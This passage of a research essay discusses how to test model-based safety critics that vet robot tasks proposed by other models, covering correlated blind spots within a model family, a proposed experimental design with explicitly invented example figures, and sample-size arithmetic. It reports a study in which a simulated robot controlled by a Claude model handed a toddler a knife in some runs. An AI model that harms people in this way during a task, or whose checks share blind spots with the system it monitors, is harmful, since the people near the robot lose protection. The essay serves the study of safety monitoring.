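| 2.0, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from hospital reports | Proposed actions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with set questions | Five people per case |
| 2.0, video | Veo 3, from hospital reports | Set questions | Five people per video |
| 2.0, images | Imagen, with prompts from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a list of robot limits | People |

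People supplied the answers, so Gemini could not mark its own misjudgements as correct. But people can only label the cases they are given. If Gemini does not recognise a kind of danger, it is unlikely to generate scenarios about it, and a Gemini critic may not flag the omission.

Jindal and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from real injuries in a database covering about 100 US hospitals, which can include injuries a model would not have thought of. However, the database covers injuries to people, so it would not prompt a scenario about a sleeping kitten. An image generator also probably draws easily recognizable kittens, so a generated picture is less likely to fool a VLM than a bad frame from a moving robot.

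The team also removed cases on which the human raters disagreed too much. That makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes ambiguous scenes, perhaps including a kitten curled up between two plush cats. Several models may be especially likely to fail together on such scenes.

The manual images in the first version avoid most of these problems. Sermanet and colleagues added them because model-generated data might have biases they had not foreseen. According to the dataset's description on TensorFlow's website, people took the photographs and wrote the instructions so that no one could tell whether an instruction is desirable without seeing the image. A critic like AutoRT's, which receives only the text of a task, could only guess.

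Models can write the rules as well as the test. Sermanet and colleagues had models generate robot constitutions from the data and then amend the rules to add nuance. Judgements based on the best generated constitution matched people's 84.3% of the time. In one comparison, amendment raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. This could produce better rules than AutoRT's short list. But if one model family writes both the constitution and the test scenarios, a danger it overlooks can be missing from both, and the score will not reflect the omission.

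*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes a strict approach to a similar problem. In its example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), a robot company uses Gemini 2.5 to write code. When the company counts its different checking tools, it must leave out any that Gemini helped to build. The paper argues that the tools' blind spots would otherwise align "by construction", so several tools might catch no more than one would. It does not measure this effect, and it is probably too pessimistic about benchmarks with human labels and real injury reports. Still, a developer whose robot uses Gemini should not treat a good score on a Gemini-written test as evidence that its checks are independent.

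### A proposed test

The scores from these benchmarks do not separate shared evidence from shared reasoning. The test proposed below could do so. The results used to illustrate it are invented.

A research team first runs the proposer in real rooms with its usual prompt. The team saves every proposed task with the camera image and the VLM's description, but the robot does not carry out the tasks. A person in the room then labels each task. This person can walk around an object or pick it up, so the label doesn't depend on the camera.

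The labeller records separately whether the task is unsafe and whether it is infeasible, because AutoRT's tests combined the two. The labeller also notes which object the robot would have gripped, since "pick toy" is dangerous only if the object identified as a toy is actually a kitten. To avoid automation bias, the labeller should not know what any critic decided.

Critics then judge all the tasks, including the safe ones, because a critic that rejected everything would never miss a hazard. Each critic judges every task four times, with different information:

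- the task text alone, as in AutoRT
- the task text and the VLM's original description
- the task text and the camera image
- the task text and a description that a person has corrected.

A corrected description might state that the object listed as a toy is a sleeping kitten, but it should not mention danger or the rules. People also need to check and rewrite the descriptions of safe scenes in the same style, or the critic could treat a correction as a hint to reject the task.

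The team does all this with each of two critics, one from the proposer's family and one from another, which makes eight combinations. The rules and the rest of the prompt stay the same. If the critics return scores, the team can set their thresholds so that both wrongly reject the same share of safe tasks. This keeps a critic from appearing better at telling safe tasks from unsafe ones just because it is stricter.

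### Separating evidence from reasoning

The effect of faulty evidence is the difference between a critic's results with the original descriptions and with the corrected ones. Suppose a critic accepts 60 of 300 unsafe tasks with the original descriptions and 24 with the corrected ones. The critic, tasks and rules are the same, so faulty or missing information in the descriptions explains the net drop of 36 acceptances.

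Other comparisons measure narrower effects. Comparing results from the task text alone with those from the original description shows how much AutoRT lost by withholding the description from its critic. Comparing results from the image with those from the corrected description shows how much the critic loses when it has to interpret the scene itself.

The closest published experiment to this last comparison suggests that the loss could be large. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded safely to written descriptions. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates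 don't apply to ordinary use. Controlling a robot also takes many more steps than answering a question, so misreading the scene may not explain the whole difference.

Jindal and colleagues found a similar gap in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less. But the videos and the written scenarios were different cases, so some of the gap could come from one set being harder than the other.

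To isolate shared reasoning, the team gives every critic the corrected descriptions and varies the critics' model family. With only one proposer, if the critic from its family misses 20% of the proposer's unsafe tasks and the outside critic misses 14%, the outside critic may just be better. The team therefore adds a proposer from the second family and has both critics judge both sets of tasks, much as Jin and colleagues had VLMs judge one another's answers.

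| Critic | Misses among family A's unsafe tasks | Misses among family B's unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From family A | 20% | 12% |
| From family B | 14% | 16% |

In this example, the critics miss an average of 18% of the unsafe tasks proposed by their own family and 13% of those proposed by the other. The 5-point difference is evidence of shared reasoning. Neither a lenient critic nor a proposer whose unsafe tasks are unusually subtle could cause it alone, because each critic and each proposer counts equally towards both averages.

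The team can repeat this comparison with images instead of corrected descriptions. If the difference grows from 5 points to 9, the extra 4 points would be evidence that related models also tend to misread the same images.

Both critics might also accept some unsafe tasks even with corrected descriptions. The cause could be a gap in the rules, which all the critics share, or a judgement that is hard for models in general. The team could add a rule that covers those tasks and run them again to find out which.

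### Asking each critic twice

The team should also ask each critic to judge every task twice, in separate calls and with some randomness in its output. Han, whose model of repeated checks appeared earlier, shows that two verdicts per case are enough to estimate how strongly a critic's errors are correlated. With m as the critic's miss rate on unsafe tasks, the earlier formula for two correlated critics rearranges to:

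correlation = (share of unsafe tasks accepted both times − m²) / (m × (1 − m))

Suppose a critic judges 300 unsafe tasks twice. It accepts 16 of them both times, 28 once and 256 never. It has wrongly accepted a task in 60 of 600 verdicts, so its miss rate, m, is 10%. If the two verdicts were independent, the critic would accept only about 3 tasks both times. The correlation between the verdicts is (0.053 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.48, so a second call to this critic adds much less protection than the 10% miss rate suggests.

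Han tested the method on 4,000 simulated cases with a true correlation of 0.30. The estimate was 0.27 with two verdicts per case and almost exactly right with three or more.

The same data show what a second family adds. Suppose 16 of the 300 tasks are missed by both of two calls to one critic, but only 9 are missed by both critics when two families get one call each. The second family then catches 7 more hazards than a second call to the first critic would. With three or more critics, the team should directly count the tasks that all of them miss. Han cites a proof by Chen that the correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often the whole group fails together.

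The test needs unsafe tasks that come from the proposer the robot will use. Han warns that testing with a third party's errors measures the wrong thing. AutoRT's critic, for example, did better on tasks from a prompt that asked for unsafe ones than on tasks from the proposer that was given the constitution. An engineer's list of hazards would probably resemble the deliberately unsafe tasks, which involved knives and broken windows.

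A high correlation between errors does not show what caused it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied fixed-rule programs that check answers to maths questions. A small language model answered each of about 25,000 questions eight times. The checking errors within each group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, so by Kish's formula the eight verdicts were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. Shared training could not explain this correlation, because the checkers were not learned models.

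Xin points out that some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The correlation also varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. A robotics team should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each kind of hazard, such as heat, sharp objects and animals, as well as for all tasks together. Xin found such estimates unstable for categories with fewer than 100 groups.

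### How many tasks the test needs

A critic that misses 1% of unsafe tasks has about a 5% chance of judging 300 of them without a miss, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is 0.049. If a critic misses none of 300 unsafe tasks, the team can be 95% confident that the critic's miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%.

In AutoRT's ordinary scenes, 12% of the proposals were unsuitable. At that rate, the team would have to label about 2,500 proposals to find 300 unsuitable ones. If each label takes a minute, that is 42 hours of work, which is easily manageable for a company with a robot fleet. But many of AutoRT's unsuitable tasks may have been infeasible rather than dangerous. If only 1% of proposals are dangerous, the team would have to label 30,000 to find 300 dangerous ones, which would take about 500 hours.

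The tasks also need to come from many scenes. Suppose the 300 come from only 30 scenes, with 10 in each, and errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.3. By Kish's formula, they give about as much information as 81 independent tasks, so a perfect score would only show that the miss rate is below about 4%. To calculate margins of error, the team should resample whole scenes rather than single tasks, as Xin did with groups of answers.

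Comparing families takes more data than testing one critic. With 300 unsafe tasks from each of two proposers, the margin of error on the 5-point difference in the table would be about 4 points. The team could barely distinguish that difference from chance, and a 2-point difference would need several times as many tasks. To show that fewer than 1 hazard in 1,000 gets past both critics, the team would need about 3,000 unsafe tasks with none missed by both, which would take 25,000 proposals at AutoRT's rate of unsafe proposals.

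Even a large test can miss a rare blind spot. If a blind spot affects 1 in 1,000 unsafe tasks, there is a 74% chance that a test of 300 unsafe tasks includes none of the affected ones. In that case, asking the critic about the same tasks again won't reveal the blind spot.

Even if the test contains such tasks, it is hard to tell whether the critic accepts them always or nearly always. Han simulated one checker that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. With five checks per answer, the two were almost indistinguishable, because an answer with a 97% chance of acceptance passes all five checks 86% of the time. With 50 checks, the difference was clear. The difference matters little for a robot that makes two or three checks, since nearly all of those answers would pass either way.

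To look for rare blind spots, the team can stage unusual hazards based on accident reports and suggestions from people who did not write the robot's rules. It should report these results separately because they can reveal kinds of cases that the critics miss, but not how often a robot will encounter them.

The team would also have to repeat the test whenever the models change, which happens often. According to Utomo, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in April 2026 and scheduled it for shutdown on 31 August. It scored 47.2% on following safety instructions, compared with 97.9% for ER 2, so measurements of the old model's misses would be a poor guide to the new one's. If only the critic changes, the team can reuse the labelled tasks. If the proposer changes, it will write different unsafe tasks, and people will have to label the new ones.
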